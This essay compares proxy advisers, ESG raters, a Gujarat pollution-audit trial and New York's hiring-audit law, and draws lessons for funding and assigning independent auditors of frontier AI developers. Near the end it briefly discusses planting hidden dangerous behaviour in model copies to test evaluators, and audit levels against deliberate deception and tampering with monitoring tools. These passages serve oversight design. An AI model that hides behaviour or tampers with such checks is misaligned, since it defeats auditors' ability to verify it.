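On 5 August 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter telling ISS, then a new firm, that it had no intention of challenging it under competition law. The department had understood that ISS would advise only on voting and not on how companies ran their businesses. It now considers ISS's consulting at odds with that understanding and is also worried about how few advisers there are. It added that funds may lawfully follow an adviser's recommendations. Gerking, Folio and George (2026), in *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny*,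 stress that the withdrawal neither accuses ISS of breaking the law nor starts a case against it, though it clears the way for one. Five states had already sued ISS over its treatment of sustainability, and no court has ruled on their allegations.

In September 2026, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposed letting state law and company rules determine the role of shareholder proposals. If companies then exclude more proposals, advisers will have fewer contentious recommendations to make.

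Nobody yet knows whether weaker advisers have made funds more deferential to management. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reports that average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% in the 2026 season, its highest level in recent years. This doesn't look like deference, but shareholders also submitted fewer proposals. If they stopped submitting the weakest ones, average support could have risen even if every fund had become a little more deferential.

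### Would AI tools vote more independently?

Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues expect votes to become less uniform as more managers decide for themselves with the help of AI. That seems likely if managers give their systems different policies, but less certain if the policies are similar and the systems run on the same few models. Kim and colleagues found that language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, so two managers with separate AI systems could misread the same pay plan in the same way.

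ISS's judgements could also influence votes after funds stop buying its recommendations. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes putting ISS's principles into a Claude model's instructions and comparing its answers on 35 real shareholder proposals with ISS's. The columnist Matt Levine has wondered whether asset managers will train their voting systems on the past recommendations of ISS and Glass Lewis. If they did, a fund could cancel its subscription and still repeat the adviser's mistakes. Investors would also find it harder to trace the sources of the fund's votes than they do now, when they can at least compare its record with ISS's recommendations.

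Companies are likely to adapt to these systems as they adapted to ISS. Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues already advise boards to write disclosures with AI readers in mind. Clearer explanations would help human readers too, but a company that learned which phrases a popular model favours could improve its results at many funds at once.

Hu and colleagues worry more about the human part of the process. A manager can generate thousands of recommendations cheaply, but having people check them is expensive, so competition may push managers to check less. Managers could test how independent their systems are by running them on the same set of old proposals, some containing known errors, and comparing which errors each system missed. Votes that differ only because the managers chose different policies would not show that the systems catch different mistakes.

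### Followers and enemies of AI graders

ISS used its 2011 cutoff to decide which companies to examine more closely. Because so many funds followed the result, a company whose returns were slightly below the median could expect to lose almost four points of support. AI graders could have a similar effect without intending it. OpenAI's overall score in the Future of Life Institute's index fell by only 0.03 points when its grade changed from a C+ to a C. If many buyers required a C+, OpenAI would lose all their business at once. The institute could discourage such rules by marking which grades were close to a cutoff and which depended on disputed judgements, much as Hu and colleagues want voting advisers to do.

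Laws can also lead buyers to follow grades they would otherwise only have consulted. If a company could meet its legal duty of care just by buying a model with a good safety grade, many companies would have no reason to look further. The SEC staff's letters about conflicts of interest seem to have worked this way. A law could instead require buyers to record why the grade was relevant to their own use of the model.

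The political attacks on proxy advisers have focused on climate and diversity, although some of the best evidence of harm concerns executive pay. An influential AI grader should likewise expect opponents to attack its most contentious judgements, whether or not they are its least accurate. The Future of Life Institute's index gives companies credit for their stance on regulation and for endorsing the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence. A politician who dislikes those indicators could use them to discredit the whole index, including its findings on dangerous abilities. Publishing the policy indicators as a separate score would partly protect the rest of the index.

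Rules that politicians present as transparency measures can also favour lenient grades. Hu and colleagues criticise the Texas law for placing heavier burdens on recommendations against management than on those in its favour. If an AI grader had to give extra justification or risk a lawsuit only when it failed a developer, it would have a reason to pass doubtful cases. If it followed Glass Lewis's response to political pressure and let every client choose its own criteria, opponents would have no single verdict to attack, but the public would lose a common grade for comparing developers.

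## ESG ratings, where the raters disagree

Critics of ISS and Glass Lewis complain that too many funds vote the same way. Investors who buy environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings have the opposite problem, because raters often disagree about the same company. These ratings score companies on matters such as carbon emissions, treatment of workers and board independence. *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) reports that investors' spending on them rose from $200 million in 2014 to $500 million in 2018.

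ESG raters do much the same work as the publishers of AI safety scorecards. Both judge conduct largely from what companies disclose, and both combine unlike measures. An ESG rater may combine water use with executive pay, as the Future of Life Institute combines benchmark results with whistleblowing policies. Credit rating agencies can compare their ratings with later defaults, but ESG raters have no agreed outcome to test theirs against. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *ESG*, most ESG measurement has covered companies' activities rather than the results. But ESG raters cover thousands of companies, so researchers can study their disagreements in a way that isn't possible with nine AI developers.

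### How two raters can differ

Two raters can differ in scope (what they count), measurement (how they score it) or weights (how much each part matters). Suppose raters A and B both score an AI company out of 100. At first they look only at its testing, which both score at 80, and its security, which both score at 40, and they weight the two equally. Rater B then changes its method three times, keeping each change.

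| Change to B's method | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60 | 60 |
| Scope: B also counts whistleblower protection, which it scores at 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Measurement: B judges testing by how long outside evaluators had with the model, and scores it at 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Weights: B counts security twice | 60 | 55 |

After the second change the overall scores match again, so anyone who compared only the totals would miss that the raters disagree about what to count and how good the testing is. If both raters published their category scores, a reader could drop whistleblower protection and weight the rest equally. That would remove the differences in scope and weights, but the reader would still have to find out whether the testing deserved 80 or 50.

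### Six raters and 924 companies

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) estimated how much each kind of difference contributes to disagreement between raters. They compared the 2014 ratings of 924 companies by KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. The correlation between two raters' overall scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A company in Sustainalytics's top tenth could be rated below average by another rater. For comparison, Berg and colleagues took the letter grades from an older study of credit ratings, converted them to numbers and found a correlation of 0.99.

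The six raters used 709 indicators in total. Berg and colleagues sorted these into 64 categories, such as water and product safety, and averaged each rater's indicators within each category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each rater's overall scores. The weighted averages explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in those scores.

With these estimates, they could divide the gap between any two raters' ratings into three parts. Scope is the part due to categories that only one of the raters uses. Measurement is the part due to different scores in the categories both raters use, which they isolated by applying the same weights to both sets of scores. Weights account for the rest. On average, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weights 6%.

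Differences in weights explain only a small share of the disagreement, which is surprising because the raters' priorities look so different. KLD gave the most weight to climate risk management, product safety and executive pay, while Moody's ESG favoured diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. The raters disagreed even on some simple facts. The correlation between them was only 0.59 on whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, which public records show. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG tended to reach opposite conclusions.

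The exact split depends on how broadly Berg and colleagues defined their categories. If one rater judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases, they count the difference as measurement, but it could also count as scope. Had they matched only identical indicators, all the disagreement would have been scope. Another set of categories raised measurement's share to 60%, and another statistical method made scope about as important as measurement. Weights mattered little in each case, so persuading raters to adopt the same weights would not reduce the disagreement much.

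The KLD and MSCI ratings were an exception, with measurement accounting for only 17% of their disagreement and scope for 81%. MSCI owned both, and they probably used similar data.

### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues also found that a rater's overall view of a company seems to influence its scores in separate categories. They call this the rater effect, which psychologists know as the halo effect. Knowing which company was being scored explained 22% of the variation in category scores, and knowing both the company and the rater explained 38%. After they allowed for each company's strengths and weaknesses in particular categories, adding the rater still increased the share explained by 15 percentage points. Good management throughout a company would not easily explain the increase, because it should raise the scores from all six raters.

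One possible cause is that analysts specialise in companies rather than subjects, so an analyst who admires a company may rate it generously in every category. Another is the use of questionnaires. S&P Global told the researchers that some raters won't give a good score on an indicator if the company left the matching question blank, whatever its performance. A company that ignores the questionnaire then scores badly in many categories. Berg and colleagues did not establish which explanation was right.

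A rater effect could also make the AI Safety Index's risk assessment grades weaker evidence for SaferAI's ranking than they seemed. The same panel graded both risk assessment and safety frameworks, using SaferAI's indicators for the latter, so an impression from one domain could have carried over to the other. The institute could reduce this risk by assigning different reviewers to each domain.

### Would more graders cure herding?

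ESG raters disagree too much to be just copying each other, and their disagreement can be useful. If each rating were a company's true quality plus an independent error, a correlation of 0.54 between raters would mean that each rating correlated at about 0.73 with true quality, and the average of all six at about 0.94. An investor who bought all six ratings would therefore know much more than one who bought only one.

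Real ratings are unlikely to do so well. The raters all use companies' own disclosures, so part of the 0.54 correlation may reflect shared error, which averaging would not remove. Under the rater effect, a rater's mistakes about one company also tend to run in the same direction. And if the raters are measuring different things, there is no single true value for the average to approach. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) still conclude that the ratings contain a real signal, especially about the relationship between ESG performance and stock returns. They oppose standardising the ratings because this would fix in place an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate, and would discourage research into better ones.

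Disagreement also weakens the incentive to improve. A company that pays for safer factories might rise in one rating but not others, so it can't be sure investors will notice. If a board ties executives' bonuses to one rating, that score may rise without the company improving. In a later summary of their research, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi reported that when raters disagreed more about a company, its share price was more volatile around the release of new ratings, and it was less likely to raise money from outside investors. Uncertainty about the company itself might partly explain both the disagreement and the reluctance to raise money.

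Companies can also quote their best score. Berg and colleagues argue that ratings shopping does not apply to ESG ratings because investors pay for them. Where investors do pay, a company can't hire a lenient rater, but it can still advertise its most favorable rating. If ratings follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.54 between raters, the best of six ratings for a company of exactly average overall quality would be about 0.86 standard deviations above the mean, enough to place it in the top fifth of companies. With a correlation of 0.99, the best of six would be only about 0.13 standard deviations above the mean. More graders therefore help readers who see all the grades, but they also give a company more chances to find a flattering one.

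### When disclosure increases disagreement

In a 2022 study in The Accounting Review, Christensen and colleagues found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, even though more information might be expected to bring their ratings closer together. They compared ratings by MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics for 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016. Disagreement about a given company also grew as it disclosed more.

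Companies choose how much to disclose, so something else might have caused the pattern. The researchers therefore looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times. After disclosure became compulsory, disagreement about the affected companies rose compared with companies elsewhere. This is stronger evidence that disclosure itself increased disagreement.

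Their explanation is that raters fill gaps in similar ways. If a company doesn't report on a problem that matters in its industry, all the raters are likely to assume the worst. If the problem is minor, they may all assign the industry average. Once the company publishes a figure, such as its injury rate, each rater has to decide whether it is good or bad. So some of the earlier agreement came from raters making the same guess, and losing it may be an improvement.

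Christensen and colleagues found the effect mainly in environmental and social scores. They suggest that governance is different because investors and official codes have largely settled what good governance looks like. But in *Aggregate Confusion*, raters agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.53 for environmental scores and 0.42 for social ones. The two studies used different raters, and Christensen and colleagues examined how disagreement changes with disclosure, while *Aggregate Confusion* measured its level. Even so, the low correlation makes it harder to believe that shared standards explain why governance is different.

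Raters also disagreed more about what a company had achieved than about whether it had a policy. Christensen and colleagues worry that raters will respond by concentrating on policies, which are easier to agree about but may change nothing. The Future of Life Institute's newer standard for safety frameworks carries the same risk because it mostly checks what the documents contain. If new laws make AI developers disclose more, scorecards may differ more, but that would not by itself mean that the disclosures were useless.

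### The EU's rules for ESG raters

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) has applied to ESG raters since 2 July 2026. It requires raters to use rigorous, systematic methods that they can justify, and to review them at least once a year. Raters must publish an overview of their methods, data sources and limitations, including any use of AI. They must give separate environmental, social and governance ratings, or disclose the weights behind a combined one. Before rating a company for the first time, they must give it at least two working days' notice so it can point out factual errors, but the company has no right to influence the method or the result.

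To limit conflicts of interest, the regulation bars a rater from offering consulting, credit ratings or audits. The ban applies only to the rating company, so a parent group can still own a separate consulting business, much as ISS does. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the raters, can intervene if such a tie creates a conflict. Analysts may not rate a company whose shares they own or where they worked in the past year, and they may not negotiate fees with the companies they rate. ESMA can fine a rater up to 10% of its annual turnover.

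The regulation forbids ESMA and governments from interfering with the content of ratings or with raters' methods. Its drafters considered a variety of methods good for users and for competition. This prevents officials from imposing one flawed method on everyone, but much of the disagreement will probably remain. Publishing the weights addresses the smallest of the three sources of disagreement that Berg and colleagues identified. The right to correct errors should help with measurement, although raters may keep trade secrets. Berg and colleagues had suggested making raters map their data to a common set of categories, so that investors could compare scores for the same subject, but the regulation only requires raters to state whether their topics match those in the EU's reporting standards.

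The EU's ESG ratings regulation exempts non-profits that publish free ratings for non-commercial purposes, so a similar law for AI graders would probably leave out the Future of Life Institute's index. Small raters can register without full authorisation for up to three years. During that time they must disclose their methods, but the ban on consulting does not apply to them. In August 2026, ESMA's *List of registered ESG providers in accordance with the Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2026) included Creditreform Rating in Germany and Ecomate in Italy as small raters registered this way.

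Larger raters already working in the EU had until 2 August to tell ESMA they would continue and until 2 November to apply for authorisation, according to ESMA's *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026). Raters that met both deadlines can keep working while ESMA considers their applications. Morningstar Sustainalytics (2026) announced in July that it had given notice and would apply. The law firm Linklaters notes that the detailed rules on disclosure and the separation of businesses came out only on 28 July, almost four weeks after the date from which they apply. The European Commission has until January 2029 to assess whether the regulation, including its ban on interfering with raters' methods, has made the ratings more reliable.

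## An experiment on who pays the auditor

The American plan to assign credit rating agencies to new securities never took effect, so nobody found out whether it would have made ratings more accurate. The closest test is a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how some factories got their auditors, then paid engineers to measure the pollution again and see which auditors had told the truth.

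### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year to sample its wastewater and chimney gases and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. To reduce the risk of unreliable audits, the court required auditors to have relevant degrees and be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

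These rules gave auditors a strong reason to be lenient, because the factory could hire someone else next time. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $500) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court, unsuccessfully, to scrap the scheme because the regulator wasn't following up on the audits.

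Some auditors were still accurate. *What Does Reputation Buy* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares 17 audit firms that factories had chosen. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, but some by far more than others, and factories with more accurate auditors received fewer costly penalties. The most likely explanation is that cleaner factories hired reputable auditors to convince the regulator that they had little to hide. Reputation kept a few honest auditors in business, but most factories preferred less honest ones. Accurate auditors also seemed to earn more, though with only 17 firms this could be chance.

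### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 factories in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- Random assignment: the researchers drew each factory's auditor from the firms that had volunteered, so a firm could no longer win work by being lenient.
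- Pooled payment: auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough for the work and a small profit, from money the researchers had raised.
- Repeat measurements: engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits the engineers would check.
- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only: the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

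Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups. About six months after the last audits, a final survey measured pollution at 408 of the factories.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded it, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where the engineers found only 19%.

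The auditors were apparently inventing numbers, because they reported a cluster of readings just below the limit and the engineers found no such cluster. A real cluster could form if factories cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if the regulator set the limit at a level most of them could just meet, but then the engineers would have found it too. A narrow pass is a good number to invent because it protects the client and attracts less attention than a spotless result. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the engineers did, so some may have written down a narrow pass without measuring, even when the factory was clean.

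| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of all readings that auditors passed, compared with engineers | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Across all pollutants, about 56% of readings under the old system were actually within the limits, but auditors passed about 85%. The new system cut these false passes by roughly 80%. This can't be explained by better auditors joining the new system, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and passed fewer readings under the new one. Some false reporting continued, and auditors under the new system still reported too many readings just within the limits.

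### The dirtiest factories cleaned up most

Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A shorter report on the trial, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), found that one measure of organic pollution in wastewater averaged about 300 milligrams per litre at factories under the old system and 150 under the new one.

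Yet the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, and many started so far over the limits that they still exceeded them. These factories also risked the harshest penalties from an honest report. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

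The size of the average cut in pollution is less certain than its direction, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system's benefits are $7,300 per factory and its costs $1,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about how much harm pollution does.

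The researchers also tested whether inspecting factories more often was enough. According to preliminary results in the shorter report, extra inspections more than doubled visits and formal citations, but costly penalties hardly rose. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The two estimates are too imprecise to prove that better audits are more effective than more inspections, but finding violations seems to achieve little if costly penalties don't follow.

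### Which part did the work?

The trial had too few factories to test each part of the new system separately. The part with the best evidence is paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump under the old system. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise the bonuses, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

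The evidence that the repeat measurements helped is weaker. Auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old system when engineers had recently checked their work at one, presumably because they realised that checks could happen there too. Higher income alone explains little, since audit firms working under both systems earned the extra money and still under-reported at factories that had hired them.

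Nobody tested random assignment or pooled payment alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose, they would look for a lenient auditor whoever paid the bill. A randomly assigned auditor who earned less than the measurements cost would still have a reason to skip them. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings. This argument is persuasive, but it means a government that adopts only one part can't count on the results of the whole package.

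Audits can improve without removing every conflict of interest. Reports became much more accurate under the new system, even though factories could still hire audit firms for consulting, which often paid more than auditing.

### What Gujarat and India did next

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, explains that software now chooses the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials have any say. Factories pay a fixed fee for the audit.

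Audits after the reform still had serious faults. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) reviewed reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues* (2022) found that only six had calculated total air pollution, five of them incorrectly. Some readings did not match the regulator's own inspections, and the regulator, which had lost 223 posts in 2018, had not asked auditors about the missing figures. The review did not compare audits before and after the reform, and it included refineries and power stations, whereas the trial covered small and medium-sized factories. It therefore shows that an independent auditor can do poor work if nobody checks it, but not that random assignment failed.

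India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August 2025 that also require random assignment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that a project's owner assigns. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India also needs pooled fees and repeat audits, which would bring the national scheme closer to the one Duflo and colleagues tested.

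### Who would pay and assign AI evaluators?

A similar scheme for AI would start with a pool of money. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, also describes benefits of a central fund. The researchers in Gujarat raised the money themselves but recommended charging factories in future, and a government could charge AI developers in the same way. The charge could rise with a developer's revenue, as long as it didn't depend on the evaluation's result. Setting the evaluator's fee would be harder. Gujarat's audits were much alike, but an AI evaluation can take days or months, and a fixed fee that was too low would encourage evaluators to skip tests. Paying for time spent, up to a limit, would reduce that risk.

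A regulator could then draw an evaluator from a list of qualified organisations with no ties to the developer. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) expects public appointment to reduce conflicts of interest but also to cause delays. It warns that private auditors may get less access than a public body would, and may need security clearances. The evaluator would therefore need a legal right to test the model properly. Otherwise the developer could give it only three days. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn how a client works. Longer assignments would suit AI.

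The shortage of evaluators is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat's trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas there might be three organisations qualified to run a particular test for dangerous biological knowledge. If a developer released six models a year and a regulator drew one of the three at random each time, each evaluator would have a 91% chance of testing at least one of them. Evaluators and developers would soon know each other well, and an evaluator's staff might still hope for jobs at the developer. Even so, a lenient report would no longer improve an evaluator's chance of getting the next assignment. For the most important models, a regulator could skip the draw and use all three. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) similarly proposes early access for a group of auditors not chosen by the developer.

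### What could an evaluator measure again?

Automated tests are the easiest to repeat. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of them on a saved copy of the same model. Suppose the first evaluator reports that the model refused 95% of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the second finds that it refused only 80% of a random 200 of them. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, so the two must have used different settings or scored the answers differently, or one of them must have made a mistake.

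The comparison with Gujarat fails when the test is poor. The engineers there measured the pollution that the law was meant to reduce. A model that refuses 1,000 badly chosen requests might still help a skilled attacker, so both evaluators could agree on a misleading result. A second evaluator also cannot check a judgement that catastrophic risk is "low" by repeating a measurement.

Gujarat also had a separate group to do the checking, because the engineering colleges never audited the kind of factory in the trial. In AI, most of the people qualified to check one evaluator's work are employed by other evaluators, and they may go easy on an organisation that could soon be checking them. Government institutes could do some of the checking. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, but it would have to recruit from the same few hundred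 specialists.

Paying AI evaluators for accuracy could do harm if accuracy meant matching a second evaluator's opinion. Auditors in Gujarat earned more by matching a physical measurement, but evaluators paid to match an opinion would have a reason to guess the consensus, so the scheme would reward herding. Duflo and colleagues describe an alternative from the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought this impractical for pollution, because the regulator would have to encourage factories to pollute. It would be easier with AI, because a public body could train a hidden dangerous behaviour into a copy of a model and pay a bonus to evaluators who found it. The planted flaws would have to vary, because evaluators might otherwise get better at finding them than at finding real ones.

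Leniency toward AI developers would also be harder to spot from the results alone. Gujarat's false readings stood out because hundreds of factories faced the same numerical limits. A dozen leading AI models a year, each tested differently, would be too few to reveal a cluster of results just below a danger threshold.

The first trial could therefore use tests of safeguards on models that are already public. More firms can do this work, they don't need the developer's permission, and repeating a test is inexpensive. Researchers could let developers choose and pay the evaluator for half the models, assign evaluators at random to the rest, and then have one independent team repeat a sample of the tests from both groups.

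## Laws and proposals for auditing AI developers

Lawmakers have begun to require outside audits of AI without first running a trial like Gujarat's. One of the earliest laws covers hiring software rather than the most capable models, but it has been in force long enough to observe how employers and officials respond.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. According to *Pramana* (2026), a paper on checking the claims of AI agents, an employer that uses software to score or recommend job candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates ten business days in advance. The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If the software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one and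 reports a ratio of 0.8.

An employer can do all this without making its hiring any fairer. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law doesn't require employers to act when an audit finds a disparity. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 therefore meets the audit requirement, as does one that publishes 1.0, although other discrimination laws still apply to both. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software chooses suitable people, so software that picked candidates at random would score close to 1.0.

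According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let some employers base their audits on data from other organisations that run the same software. An employer with unusual applicants could then publish a good result that has little to do with its own hiring. The rules also leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability and the range of groups covered among the law's weak points. Their company sells software for complying with the law, so they know the law in detail but would also gain from a more demanding one.

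The law lets employers decide whether it covers them, so they can avoid the audit by deciding that it doesn't. Employers published only nineteen audits in the law's first six months. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, thinks it is exempt or doesn't use such software. Wright, Muenster and colleagues called their 2024 study of the law *Null Compliance* because of this ambiguity.

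City officials had trouble telling these cases apart too. New York State's comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*) and judged it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). State auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The comptroller's statement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city struggled most to catch violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

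Regulators of frontier AI would notice a missing audit more easily, because they have perhaps a dozen leading developers to track, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would therefore do better to obey the law but keep the audit narrow.

### What the newer AI laws ask of outsiders

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers that sign it commit to appointing qualified outsiders to evaluate models that could pose systemic risks. There are exceptions, including one for a developer that has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. That exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it also rewards a developer that doesn't search very hard.

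California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. Neither requires an independent audit. Illinois added that requirement in July 2026 with SB 315, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Large developers there must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The three laws are otherwise nearly identical, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

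The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work. The audit is narrower than this might suggest, because auditors check whether a company has followed its own published framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). A company can therefore pass more easily by promising less. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already criticised four leading developers for weakening their pledges, and the audit gives developers another reason to weaken them.

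An Illinois auditor will see what a developer's staff do but has no duty to judge whether the promises in the developer's framework are good enough. Scorecards could partly make up for this. SaferAI grades those promises, though it can't see whether staff keep to them, so a buyer would need both results.

Under the Illinois law, developers hire their own auditors, as factories did in Gujarat before the trial. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028.

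An auditor can also miss whatever the law leaves out. Brundage and colleagues compared the California and New York laws with the EU code. All three fully cover information security. The EU code also fully covers deliberate misuse of models and unintended model behaviour, while the state laws cover these only partly and leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

### Four levels of assurance

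"Audited" could describe anything from a few weeks of sending prompts to years of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers know how much an auditor could have found. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical work | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; anything hidden on purpose | $300,000–$600,000 |
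| 2: moderate | Months on several systems, with internal records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years, with full access to models and records | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
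| 4: very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including of computer hardware | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, auditors mostly rely on the company's statements about facts they can't test. At the second, they base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests and confirming that the model they examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought the third level might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only with large investments. They designed the fourth for cases in which no party trusts any other, such as checking an agreement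 between the United States and China.

The levels also address what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is well protected but miss that staff use a version with fewer safeguards and access to more tools. Or the chatbot might refuse every dangerous request while the company stores the model's weights so carelessly that a thief could copy them and remove the protections. Illinois auditors could make the same error if a company's framework covered only its public products.

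Audit results also go out of date, because a developer can change a filter or give a model a new tool as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when they change. That requires agreement on which changes matter, and there is none yet. If every small update cancelled a certificate, developers would spend much of the year without one, but if no update did, buyers could rely on an audit of a system that no longer existed.

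### Limits on dependence, and an overseer

Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms not to depend on any single client for much of their income. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Under a 10% limit, a firm would need at least ten clients, but the Future of Life Institute grades only nine companies. A firm that audits frontier developers would therefore need other income, such as fees for auditing smaller AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher at first, which would be practical but would leave auditors more exposed to pressure.

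At the third level, they would not let the audited company pay at all. For the lower levels, they called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay for audits. A pooled fund like Gujarat's is one candidate.

The proposed overseer is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to set standards for the auditors of American public companies, inspect their work and punish bad practice. The AI version would be a non-profit whose standards would need final government approval. It could accredit auditors at different levels and in particular fields, so an expert in biological risks would not also have to be qualified to audit data centres.

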